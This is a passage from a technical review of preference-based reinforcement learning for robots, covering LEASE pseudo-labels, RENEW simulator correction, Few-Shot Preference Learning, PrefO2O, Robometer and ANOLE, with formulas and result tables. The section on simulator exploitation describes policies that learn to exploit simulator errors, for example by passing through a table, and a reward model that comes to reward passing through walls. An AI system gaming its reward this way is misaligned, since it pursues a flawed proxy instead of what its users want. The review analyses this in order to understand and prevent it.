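Pseudo-labels can also make mistakes worse, because they reinforce whatever preference the reward models already predict. Suppose the reward models wrongly give a fast delivery that spills coffee a 60% chance of being preferred to a slow, clean one. The pseudo-label treats the fast delivery as the certain winner, so training pushes the 60% towards 100%. In the next round, the reward models make the same mistake more confidently and label similar pairs the same way. A person's label could have corrected the prediction.

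The screen in step 4 has two thresholds. The three predictions of the winner's chance must average more than 85% on walking and running tasks, or 95% on tasks with a robot hand. Their standard deviation must stay below 5 or 8 percentage points, depending on the offline algorithm. On a walking task, predictions of 96%, 94% and 92% pass because they average 94% and have a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Predictions of 99%, 95% and 70% average 88%, which is high enough, but they fail because their standard deviation is 12.8 points.

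The screen limits both the harm and the benefit of pseudo-labels. A label that the reward model already predicts with confidence changes the model little, so a pair that passes the 85% threshold pushes the scores apart with an average strength below 0.15, compared with up to 0.5 for an unscreened pair. The screen also does not filter out mistakes that all three models share because they trained on the same lopsided comparisons.

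### When extra labels outweigh their errors

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + ηΩ + 4 × complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2(N_l + N_u)))

N_l is the number of real labels, N_u the number of pseudo-labels, η the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, and Ω the largest possible loss on one pair. The complexity term measures how easily reward models of this kind can fit random labels.

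More pseudo-labels shrink the last term of the bound, but wrong ones add to ηΩ. With 100 real labels and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.41, and adding 9,900 pseudo-labels reduces it to 0.04. If 12.6% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and Ω is 3, ηΩ is 0.38, which cancels the 0.37 reduction. If 5% are wrong, ηΩ is 0.15 and the pseudo-labels lower the bound. More pairs usually shrink the complexity term too, so the true break-even error rate is somewhat higher.

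The theorem assumes a value for η without proving that the screen achieves it. Its proof also treats real and simulated pairs as independent samples from one distribution, although the simulated ones come from a changing policy in an imperfect simulator. The bound therefore has no term for the simulator's errors. Liu and colleagues leave accounting for them to future work.

### LEASE with 100 labels

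The experiments used 12 sets of recordings from D4RL, six of walking and running and six of a simulated hand handling a pen, a door or a hammer. Crowd workers had labelled the walking and running pairs, and a program had labelled the others. LEASE used the first 100 labels from sets of 2,000. The table shows average scores over three runs, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. IQL (Implicit Q-Learning) is an offline algorithm that estimates values only from recorded actions.

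| Tasks | Offline algorithm | Ordinary method, 2,000 labels | No pseudo-labels, 100 labels | LEASE, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Walking and running | IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

In three of the four rows, LEASE came within two points of the method with 20 times as many labels, or beat it. But the five-point gain from pseudo-labels in the first row comes mostly from one set of walking recordings, where LEASE's score had a standard deviation of 18 points. The gain also depends on the choice of baseline. When Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary method's original code the same 100 labels, it averaged 62.8 on these tasks. Excluding that set of recordings, it averaged slightly higher than LEASE, 58.0 against 57.6.

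The number of labels made little difference on some tasks. Cutting the labels from 100 to 20 lowered LEASE's average score only from 64.4 to 63.6 on walking and running with CQL, and from 71.3 to 68.6 on the robot hand with IQL. On recordings of mediocre hopping, the ordinary method scored 56.6 with 100 labels and 55.6 with 1,000. The survival instinct of offline algorithms could explain this, but the experiments include no run without labels to test it.

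Pseudo-labels were a poor substitute for real labels where labels did matter. On cheetah recordings that mix mediocre and expert runs, IQL scored 91.0 with 2,000 real labels, 59.1 with 100, and 60.2 with LEASE. Liu and colleagues suggest that such recordings are too narrow to produce varied simulated pairs.

Removing the screen lowered scores, sometimes below those obtained without pseudo-labels. On the same cheetah recordings, unscreened pseudo-labels reduced IQL's score from 59.1 to 54.5. CQL's score rose from 48.3 to 49.9 with unscreened pseudo-labels and to 53.2 with screened ones. On the robot-hand tasks, the screen increased the accuracy of pseudo-labels from 85.4% to 87.4%, removing about one error in seven. The paper's text reports improvements of 2.8% to 6.9% on the three tasks, but the differences in its table are 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

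### How a policy exploits a simulator

When LEASE uses CQL or IQL, it trains the policy on recorded transitions, so the simulator's errors can affect the policy only through the reward model. Errors are more dangerous in Sim-OPRL and many other model-based methods, which train the policy inside the simulator. There the policy can learn to reach states that the simulator wrongly treats as favourable, which is called *model exploitation*. For example, if a coffee robot's simulator treats a table as empty space, the policy will learn to go through the table because that route is the shortest.

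*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the group behind RENEW, defines a simulator as exploitable if it scores one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. For example, a simulator is exploitable if the route through the table is worth 10 points in simulation but 2 in reality, while the route around it is worth 8 in both.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable. Take a set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Unless all the policies in the set have the same value in the simulator, or all have the same value in reality, the simulator either ranks them in exactly the right order or reverses at least one pair. If some small change raises a policy's value in the simulator but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change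 are a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two values always rise and fall together, so the rankings are identical. Reversals remain almost unavoidable even among nearly optimal policies.

Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also asks when the simulator and reality can't disagree about a pair by more than a tolerance ε each. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this holds if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is at most

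H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

Here δ is the simulator's worst error, the largest difference between the simulated and true probabilities of any outcome of any action. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold extends the horizon to only 101 steps.

The safe horizon depends on the simulator's largest error, not its average error. If the simulator predicts with probability 1 that the robot can drive through one table, and in reality it never can, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε, or two steps in this example, even if every other prediction is perfect. The results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

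### Using comparisons to correct the simulator (RENEW)

Pessimism keeps a policy away from doubtful parts of the simulator but does not correct the simulator's errors. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose correcting these errors with human comparisons. They argue that people who could not demonstrate a task can still see that a simulated robot has gone through a wall.

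The method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces a segment's reward with its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the simulator gives to each of its transitions. For segments of a single transition, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

P(first judged more realistic) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the simulator gives the robot a 60% chance of passing through the table and a 30% chance of stopping. It then predicts a 67% chance (0.6/0.9) that a person will find passing through more realistic. If the person chooses stopping, training lowers the probability of passing through relative to that of stopping.

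The labeller has to judge realism rather than success. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated run reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a realistic run takes seven. A labeller who is asked which run does the task better may choose the first, and a reward model trained on that answer would reward passing through walls.

A comparison is a weak signal about dynamics because it only shows which of two next states is more plausible, while an observed transition shows which of all possible next states occurred. A model that gives the two states probabilities of 6% and 3% predicts the same answer as one that gives them 60% and 30%, so the label can't show whether some third state is the true one.

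### A million labels or a thousand transitions

Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained simulators from scratch on comparisons of randomly chosen transitions. The four environments were small puzzles, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and 2048, in which equal tiles merge. A program gave all the labels. For each prediction, it summed the absolute differences between the predicted next state and the true one, then labelled the one with the smaller total as preferred. The table shows the final prediction error.

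| Environment | 1,000 observed transitions | 1 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle, 5 × 5 | 0.6622 | 0.0105 |
| Sokoban | 0.0198 | 0.0181 |
| 2048 | 1.2063 | 1.2024 |

A million comparisons were about as useful as a thousand transitions on Sokoban and 2048, but far more useful on the sliding-tile puzzle, so the ratio of a thousand to one is only a rough guide.

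RENEW therefore starts with a simulator already trained on recordings and chooses its questions:

1. Three dynamics models predict what each action would do in many known states, and the program measures how much they disagree.
2. It draws states with a probability proportional to that disagreement, so it picks a state with a disagreement of 0.4 four times as often as one with 0.1. It then picks an action at random.
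3. The simulator generates several possible next states, and the labeller picks the most realistic. With four candidates, this gives three comparisons, one between the winner and each of the others.
4. The program trains the simulator on these comparisons, measures the disagreement again and repeats the process.

The main test used mazes of four sizes. Each dynamics model had trained on 500 transitions, and fine-tuning added 1,600 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the simulator predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

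| Maze | Before fine-tuning | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW removed most of the errors in the two smaller mazes and more than half in the larger ones. Its advantage over random questions shrank from 6.8 points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest.

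Choosing which questions to ask also helped the simulator retain what it had already learned. Fine-tuning uses only the comparisons, not the original recordings, so it can overwrite correct predictions. On Sokoban, fine-tuning on 100,000 comparisons of random transitions raised the simulator's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026.

RENEW's rule did not always help. In a separate test with 10,000 comparisons, it did about as well as choosing questions at random. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that a simulator trained from scratch is uncertain almost everywhere, so disagreement is little help in choosing questions. In two continuous control tasks, a car that must climb a hill and a two-part pendulum, random questions did better than RENEW when each question offered two candidates. With eight candidates, RENEW did better than random questions on the pendulum, but its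 error was higher than with two.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement but did not train a policy in the corrected simulators. A maze simulator that is 97% accurate may still let the policy walk through a wall, and the theorem on safe horizons is little reassurance while one such error remains.

### Whether people could give these labels

The RENEW experiments used no human labels. As evidence that people could provide them, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite research showing that infants already expect objects to be solid and to persist. They also cite WorldModelBench, a test of video generators that collected 67,000 human judgements and found that people reliably recognise physical violations.

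That evidence concerns gross errors, and many of RENEW's questions would be harder. The two candidates come from the same simulator and may both be wrong. The program can still calculate which is closer to the truth, but a person would have to decide whether a puzzle board with two misplaced tiles is more realistic than one with two other tiles misplaced. In continuous tasks, the candidates are often nearly identical. For the simulated sepsis patients in Sim-OPRL's experiments, even a clinician might not know which of two slightly different blood pressures should follow a treatment.

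The closest measurement of labeling time comes from DROPJ, where people compared clips from a learned driving simulator, judging the driving and not its realism. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that each comparison took about seven seconds. At that pace, 1,600 labels would take about three hours, and a million would take nearly 2,000 hours. Choosing the best of four candidates gives three labels at once, so the maze experiments needed only about 530 choices, although each would probably take longer than comparing two candidates.

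When Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified more than 15% of the answers about pairs with unsafe driving, the learned behaviour broke down in every version of their method. RENEW's labeller made no errors, so RENEW's results don't show whether dynamics models trained on comparisons would tolerate errors better or worse.

### When recording is cheaper

RENEW's synthetic labeller needed the true next state to answer each question, and that state could have been used directly as training data. The roughly 530 choices in the maze experiments required about as many true transitions, close to the number each dynamics model was originally trained on. The paper does not test how much the simulator would have improved by training on those transitions. It would probably have improved at least as much as it did from the choices, because the true next state determines all three comparisons and also shows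 what really happened.

Ordinary recording often takes very little time. In DROPJ's racing game, a drive of 1,000 steps inside the simulator took about 30 seconds. If a real drive takes as long, a person can record 1,000 transitions in the time it takes to answer four comparisons. A small number of drives can be enough. Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600, but the car still drove reasonably well when they trained the simulator on only 25. That simulator could barely reproduce bends. With ten drives, the car could drive only in a trivial way.

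A thousand comparisons per transition, at seven seconds each, take about two hours, so recording a transition is cheaper unless it costs more than paying a labeller for that time. RENEW's targeted questions lower that threshold, but by an unknown amount, because they haven't been tested against targeted recordings. Comparisons make most sense where recording would be dangerous and the simulator's errors are easy to see, such as when a simulated car drives through a barrier unharmed.

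## Starting from a reward model trained on earlier tasks (Few-Shot Preference Learning)

OPRL, Sim-OPRL and LEASE all begin a new task with an untrained reward model, which has to learn even the basics from the first comparisons, such as that an arm must reach a handle before it can pull it. Few-Shot Preference Learning, by Hejna and Sadigh, instead begins with a reward model already trained on other tasks.

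### Training for a good starting point

They train this model with MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which uses two kinds of update. The *inner update* is an ordinary training step on comparisons from one earlier task:

ψ′ᵢ = ψ − α ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

Here ψ stands for the weights of the reward model, Dᵢ for the comparisons from task *i*, L for the cross-entropy loss and α for the step size. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The *outer update* then changes the starting weights ψ to lower the loss that remains after the inner update:

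ψ ← ψ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(ψ′ᵢ, Dᵢ)

β is a second step size, and this gradient takes into account how the starting weights affect the inner step. For each outer update, Hejna and Sadigh draw four tasks, with 32 comparisons per task for the inner update and 32 for the outer one.

A reward model with a single weight shows why the starting point matters. Let the reward be *w* · *x*, where *x* is a feature such as speed, and suppose the person prefers a segment whose total *x* is higher by 1. The model gives this answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−*w*)), and an inner step with α = 1 adds one minus that probability to *w*. From *w* = 0, the step gives *w* = 0.5 and raises the probability of the person's answer from 50% to 62%. From *w* = −1, a starting point fitted to a task with the opposite goal, the step is larger but only reaches *w* = −0.27, which gives a probability of 43%, still lower than the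 untrained model's 50% before it has seen any labels.

Ordinary pretraining, which fits one model to the comparisons from all earlier tasks at once, can also find *w* = 0. MAML's advantage appears in networks with more than one layer. Suppose half of a coffee robot's earlier users wanted it to be fast and half wanted it to be slow. Let the score be *u* · *v* · *x*, where *u* sets how strongly the first layer responds to speed, and *v* sets whether speed counts for or against. With *v* = 0, every value of *u* fits the mixed answers equally well, so ordinary pretraining doesn't favour any of them. But one gradient step on a comparison from a new user raises the chance of the right answer to only 53% if *u* = 0.5, and to 88% if *u* = 2. MAML's outer update favours the larger *u* because it is based on the loss after that step.

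*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar difference when learning rewards from demonstrations. In simulated homes seen through a first-person camera, meta-learning did better than training from scratch, and ordinary pretraining did worse. Hejna and Sadigh do not compare MAML with ordinary pretraining, so their experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from MAML and how much from having data on earlier tasks.

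### Resetting the reward model

For a new task, the policy acts in the environment and learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Every few thousand steps, the program collects a new batch of answers. It picks the first pairs at random and later ones by how much three reward models disagree about them, as Christiano and colleagues did.

After each batch of answers, the program resets the reward models to their pretrained weights and refits them to all the answers so far. It uses at most 40 of MAML's inner steps, stopping when the models predict 95% of the answers correctly. If they haven't reached 95% after 40 steps, the program continues training them with Adam, a standard optimiser.

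Resetting discards the previous fit, but it returns the model to the pretrained weights, and MAML prepares the model to learn quickly only from there. Fitting the first eight answers moves the model away from those weights. Those answers may also be misleading, since they compare the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy. If they push *w* to −1 in the one-weight example, the next answer is not enough to correct the mistake. Resetting *w* to 0 lets the program fit the early and late answers together.

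To test this, Hejna and Sadigh ran a version that starts from the pretrained weights but then trains continuously with Adam. It generally did better than PEBBLE, which has no pretraining, but worse than the full method. We can't attribute the difference to resetting alone, because this version also replaces MAML's inner steps with Adam.

### One twentieth of the labels

The main experiment used Meta-World, the benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks on which PEBBLE needed thousands of comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward model on ten tasks and then adapted it to six others. A program answered every comparison using the true reward. They also ran PEBBLE with 20 times as many labels. The last column of the table shows how long a person would need to provide the smaller number of labels, at the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in the 2017 experiments.

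| New task | Few-Shot labels | PEBBLE labels | Time to answer the Few-Shot labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 200 | 4,000 | 10–17 minutes |
| Close a door | 200 | 4,000 | 10–17 minutes |
| Unlock a door | 500 | 10,000 | 25–42 minutes |
| Press a button | 500 | 10,000 | 25–42 minutes |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 50–83 minutes |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 | 2.1–3.5 hours |

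Few-Shot Preference Learning reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of these tasks. On every task except pressing a button, it ended up as good as SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE did not learn a meaningful policy with the same small label budgets. Half the labels were nearly enough for closing the window (100 labels), unlocking the door (250) and sweeping (1,250).

The factor of 20 is only approximate, because Hejna and Sadigh set it in advance by dividing the largest label budgets that Lee and colleagues had allowed PEBBLE. Three of the six tasks (closing a window, closing a door and unlocking a door) weren't in the original PEBBLE experiments. The new experiments show that PEBBLE fails with the smaller budgets and works with 20 times as many labels, but it might also work with five times as many.

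The PEBBLE baseline also lacked the exploration phase that normally precedes its first questions. Hejna and Sadigh left this phase out of every method because it made little difference on the robot-arm tasks, but they acknowledge it helps with walking and running. This matters for their test on a simulated cheetah, which had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pretraining on ten other speeds. Their method needed about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000. The new speed was also an easy case for transfer because it lay halfway between two earlier speeds, 1.25 and 1.75.

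These budgets are large for a method called "few-shot". Hejna and Sadigh used 1,000 labels for the drawer-opening task. That is far fewer than the 25,000 they report PEBBLE needed, but far more than the 50 Lee and colleagues used to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip without any earlier tasks. The number of labels needed seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the method. Hejna and Sadigh say that the hardest tasks still need more feedback than they would like.

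### A million and a half earlier labels

The Meta-World experiment used many more labelled comparisons from earlier tasks than it saved on new ones. Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variants with different object positions, and each variant had 6,000 labelled comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million. A person would need 1,250 to 2,080 hours to label that many.

The six new tasks together used 4,900 labels, compared with 98,000 for PEBBLE, a saving of about 15,500 per task. If source labels are counted equally with target labels, the method would reduce the total only after about 97 new tasks. In the experiment, the source labels took almost no effort because a program computed them from the known rewards. Meta-World also provides hand-written controllers that solve the tasks, which Hejna and Sadigh used to generate the behaviour for comparison.

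If the earlier tasks have no known rewards, Hejna and Sadigh suggest generating preference labels from the policies that solved them. For the task of opening a drawer, behaviour from the drawer policy would count as better than behaviour from any other task's policy. These labels need no human judgement, but they can't show which of two ways of opening the drawer is better. Hejna and Sadigh did not test this method in their experiments.

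The policy for the new task also had to learn by acting in the environment. At 20 questions per 5,000 steps, collecting the 2,500 labels for sweeping takes about 625,000 steps. The pretrained reward model could presumably score recorded behaviour for an offline algorithm instead, though Hejna and Sadigh did not try this.

### Teaching by people

Two experiments used human answers. In the first, one expert, who knew both preference learning and the benchmarks, trained two policies with each method on each of four tasks. For each policy, the expert was asked 36 questions for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for moving a two-jointed arm to a hidden goal (the Reacher task), 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door, including questions the expert skipped. The questions for the four door policies took about an hour, or nine seconds each, including time spent waiting for training.

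The expert needed the option to skip because the pairs with the most disagreement among the reward models often looked identical, differing only slightly in the position of the arm's joints. Hejna and Sadigh therefore also chose half of the questions at random on the two Meta-World tasks and let the policy train for longer between batches.

Pretraining made the questions easier to answer. On the Meta-World tasks, the expert skipped fewer questions and agreed with the true reward more often when using Few-Shot Preference Learning. The pretrained reward drew the arm towards objects early on, so the clips differed visibly. One late question compared a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's question at the same stage compared two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

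With human answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window but made real progress on closing the door. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pretrained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh list this as a case where pretraining constrained the reward model too much. It resembles starting from *w* = −1, except that grasping the handle first is useful in many tasks and only unnecessary in this one.

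In the second experiment, four people familiar with robot learning each trained one Reacher policy per method, giving 48 answers for each policy. Few-Shot Preference Learning did better than PEBBLE for all four. Its performance dropped only when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time, though this threshold is very approximate with only four people. The reward model for this task had trained on 48,000 synthetic labels comparing random movements, so pretraining does not always require policies that solve the earlier tasks. But the tasks in this experiment differed only in where the goal was.

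### The Franka arm

Hejna and Sadigh also tested their method on a real Franka Panda arm. A program rather than a person gave the labels, 200 for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block. They trained the policies in simulation and then transferred them to the arm. The table shows the average final distance from the goal, and its last column gives the distance that the paper defines as success.

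| Task | Few-Shot | PEBBLE | Counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

Few-Shot Preference Learning got closer to every goal, but its average result never met the paper's definition of success. The paper doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. On the first pushing goal, the standard deviation was almost as large as the average, so some attempts went much better than others. These results show that a learned reward can still work to some extent when moved from simulation to a real arm, but they provide no evidence that a person could teach such an arm with few labels.

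### With fewer source labels

Hejna and Sadigh expected their method to do worse than training from scratch if a new task was too unlike the earlier ones. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent robot study, retested Few-Shot Preference Learning under harder conditions, with only three earlier tasks and 100 human labels for each, plus 100 labels for the new task. Hejna and Sadigh's method performed poorly on every task.

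They attribute the failure to a shortage of source data, and say the original work used about ten thousand labels. The original Meta-World experiment actually used 1.5 million, five thousand times as many as the retest. The retest shows that the method can't simply be moved to a setting where people also have to label the earlier tasks, but not that meta-learning fails on unlike tasks.

PrefO2O uses no labels from the target task. It encodes each pair of segments as the difference between them, and the encoding is trained to look similar across tasks. When the robot produces a new pair, the program finds similar labelled pairs from the earlier tasks and labels the new one by a weighted vote. If 70% of the weight favours the first segment, the program labels that segment as preferred with a confidence of 0.7. It lowers this confidence if the new pair is unlike anything in the data from the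 earlier tasks.

According to Wang and colleagues, this method matched or exceeded methods trained on the true reward in simulation. When the earlier tasks used a different robot, success fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. After training in simulation, a real Kinova arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and completed a pick-and-place task in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded in 2 stacking attempts and 1 pick-and-place attempt.

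Without target labels, however, the system seems unable to learn a goal that is specific to the new task. Suppose one person wants a robot to open a half-open window and another wants the robot to close it. The earlier tasks and the unlabelled new behaviour are the same for both people, so PrefO2O would have to learn the same reward for both unless the robot's observations include the goal. It seems to transfer something more general. In the learned representation, better segments were mainly those in which the gripper got closer to the object and took a more direct path. Wang and colleagues say that preferences based on qualities absent from every earlier task remain an open problem.

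### Giving the goal in words

A written instruction can supply the missing goal. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model as the reward model and gives it an instruction and a video. The model was trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and a program made the comparisons without human judgement. The program ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, an attempt at the instructed task above an attempt at another task, and a video played forwards above one that is partly rewound.

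Liang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes, some with kinds of robot it had never seen. It scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the correct one. The best competitor scored 0.50. Much of the model's score came from training on comparisons. A version trained only to predict how far a successful attempt had progressed scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

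The pretrained model was also a good starting point for fine-tuning, which is the closest parallel to Hejna and Sadigh's method. On a separate dataset of robot failures, it scored 0.44 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after. The same vision-language model, fine-tuned on that dataset without Robometer's training, reached only 0.10. But the dataset has about 11,000 recordings, so the result doesn't show that a few would be enough. Robometer's comparisons also measure whether the robot is completing the task, and two people who agree on that may still want the task done differently.

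### Carrying over how to do a task

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies such differences, for example whether a robot should pass close to an obstacle or keep well away from it. Each label names the style of a demonstration instead of ranking two segments, because either style is right when the user asks for it. A model trained on labelled demonstrations of earlier tasks learns both to follow a named style and to recognise it in a demonstration. A frozen copy of the model then labels demonstrations of the new task, and the robot's policy is trained on these labelled demonstrations.

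The real-robot tests used tasks that differed more than those in Meta-World. One test transferred the choice of a near or far path from picking up objects to pushing a bowl, and the other transferred the choice of a direct or bank shot from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested style in 92.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 52.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance with two styles.

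Simulated tests suggest that ordinary fine-tuning erased the policy's existing ability to follow a requested style. Before adapting to the new task, the policy followed the requested placement location in 80% of attempts and the requested grasp height in 88%, although it often failed at the task. Fine-tuning on unlabelled demonstrations improved task success but reduced these figures to 52% and 50%. With labels from the frozen copy, they were 83% and 90%.

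Hong and colleagues needed no human labels for the new task, but they needed 100 demonstrations of it that already contained both styles. The user can also ask only for styles named in the earlier labels. For example, if those labels covered only near and far paths, the user cannot ask for the bowl to be pushed more gently.

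## Inferring the wanted task and reusing trained policies (ANOLE and reward-free pretraining)

Few-Shot Preference Learning adapts the weights of a reward model to a new task, but must then train a policy for that task in the environment. Another approach trains policies for many tasks in advance and uses a new person's comparisons only to infer which task the person wants.

Such a system usually has a single policy network for all tasks. Besides the state, the network receives a *latent task variable* z, a short list of numbers that determines which task it performs. Training, rather than a designer, determines how these numbers change the policy's behavior. For a coffee robot, one value of z might produce fast deliveries and another slow, careful ones. To adapt to a new person, the system searches for only these few numbers and keeps the network's many weights fixed.

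### How many questions it takes

Suppose the robot knows 16 tasks and the person is equally likely to want any of them. If every question halves the remaining tasks and every answer is right, 4 questions are enough, because they leave 8, 4, 2 and then 1. In information theory terms, picking one of 16 equally likely tasks takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and each answer supplies 1 bit.

Answers that may be wrong supply less. If a share p of them is wrong at random, each answer carries at most

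1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Dividing 4 bits by this amount gives an information-theoretic estimate of the number of questions.

| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Questions to identify one of 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 |
| 6.2% | 0.66 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 14 |

These estimates are the minimum number of questions, on average, for a system that has to be right nearly every time, and a real system will usually need more. They also assume that some available pair of clips always splits the candidates evenly.

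A simple way to reduce the effect of wrong answers is to ask each of the four questions three times and take the majority answer. This uses 12 questions and, when 10% of answers are wrong, finds the right task 89% of the time. The estimate of 7.5 suggests that choosing the questions better could reduce the total.

### Keeping candidates after a wrong answer (ANOLE)

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as a Rényi–Ulam game, a version of twenty questions in which some answers may be false. Its method, ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy Oracle), first trains on many tasks with known rewards. Each training task gets its own region of z, a vector of five numbers. ANOLE also trains a preference predictor, a reward model that takes z as an extra input, on comparisons that a program labels using the known rewards.

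For a new person, it proceeds as follows:

1. The program draws 18 candidate values of z from the regions of the training tasks.
2. It draws 100 random pairs of segments from the behaviour stored during training, and predicts for each pair which segment the person would prefer under each candidate.
3. The person compares the pair that splits the candidates most evenly. Every candidate that predicted the other answer gets a mismatch.
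4. After ten questions, the program gives the policy the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

The robot doesn't have to act while it asks, because all the clips come from storage.

If the program discarded each candidate at its first mismatch, one careless answer would eliminate the right task for good. ANOLE instead assumes that at most two of the ten answers are wrong. It weights each candidate by the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out without breaking that limit, a quantity known as *Berlekamp's volume*. With m mismatches so far and n questions left, the weight is

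C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, 2 − m)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n answers to be wrong. Before the first question, every candidate has a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After it, a candidate that predicted the answer has 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and one that did not has 1 + 9 = 10. The second candidate counts for much less but can still win. Only a third mismatch reduces its weight to zero. An even split in step 3 means that the total weight left over is about the same whichever answer the person gives.

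The number of candidates follows from the same formula. Eighteen candidates have a total weight of 1,008, just under 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so ten perfect splits would leave only one candidate.

The mismatch counts also imply a probability for each candidate. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, every extra mismatch makes a candidate four times less likely, so the candidate with the fewest mismatches is the most probable.

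That candidate can still easily be wrong. At a 20% error rate, ten answers carry at most 2.8 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 7 equally likely tasks but not 18. Ten answers will also contain more than the allowed two mistakes about 32% of the time. Choosing the wrong task may matter little when neighbouring tasks are similar. For example, a robot that runs 10 degrees away from the wanted direction still makes 98% of the progress.

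### ANOLE with ten answers

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six sets of simulated walking and running tasks, which differed in the wanted direction, speed or target location. For each new task, a program used the true reward to answer ten questions and flipped 20% of its answers at random. Each result is an average of eight runs.

ANOLE clearly did better than the version that discards candidates at the first mismatch and one that asks random questions. It also beat two versions of PEARL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Actor-critic RL, unrelated to the preference-transfer method of the same name), in which a neural network reads the comparisons and estimates z directly. It beat both PEARL versions even when it asked random questions, so checking candidates against the answers one by one accounts for much of its success.

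ANOLE's careful choice of questions matters only if people make careless mistakes. When all the answers were right, discarding candidates at the first mismatch worked just as well. In another test, the program answering the questions was more likely to err when two segments had similar rewards, as a person might be. Such errors were rare on these tasks, and ANOLE did about as well as the two simpler ways of choosing questions.

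In a test with human answers, ANOLE was given 200 answers for each of three sets of tasks, and 6.2% of the answers were wrong. It scored higher than it had with the program's answers, which had a 20% error rate. The test was easy, though, because the interface drew each robot's path on a flat map and showed the assigned goal as an arrow. On two of the three sets, ANOLE only had to learn whether the robot should go forwards or backwards, which is 1 bit of information, or about 1.5 answers' worth at a 6.2% error rate. The participant was also answering according to an assigned goal rather than their own preference.

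ANOLE uses only ten labels from the target task, but its source data take a lot of work to obtain. Before it can adapt to a new person, it needs a family of tasks with known rewards and an environment in which to train on them. Ren and colleagues also trained it on rewards learned from comparisons, and it still did much better than PEARL trained on the true rewards. This removes the need for hand-written rewards but requires comparisons on every training task.

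### Learning behaviour before any reward is known

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind OPRIDE) presents FB-PbRL, a method that uses no earlier tasks. It learns from recordings that contain no rewards and prepares policies for rewards that nobody has specified yet.

It uses two networks. The *backward* network B turns each state into a list of 50 or 100 numbers. The *forward* network F predicts how much of each number the policy will collect in the future if it takes a given action now, with later steps counting for less. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in B, with weights z, then the value of an action is the same weighted sum of the numbers in F:

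reward = B(state) · z

value = F(state, action, z) · z

F takes z as an input because the future depends on which task the policy is doing.

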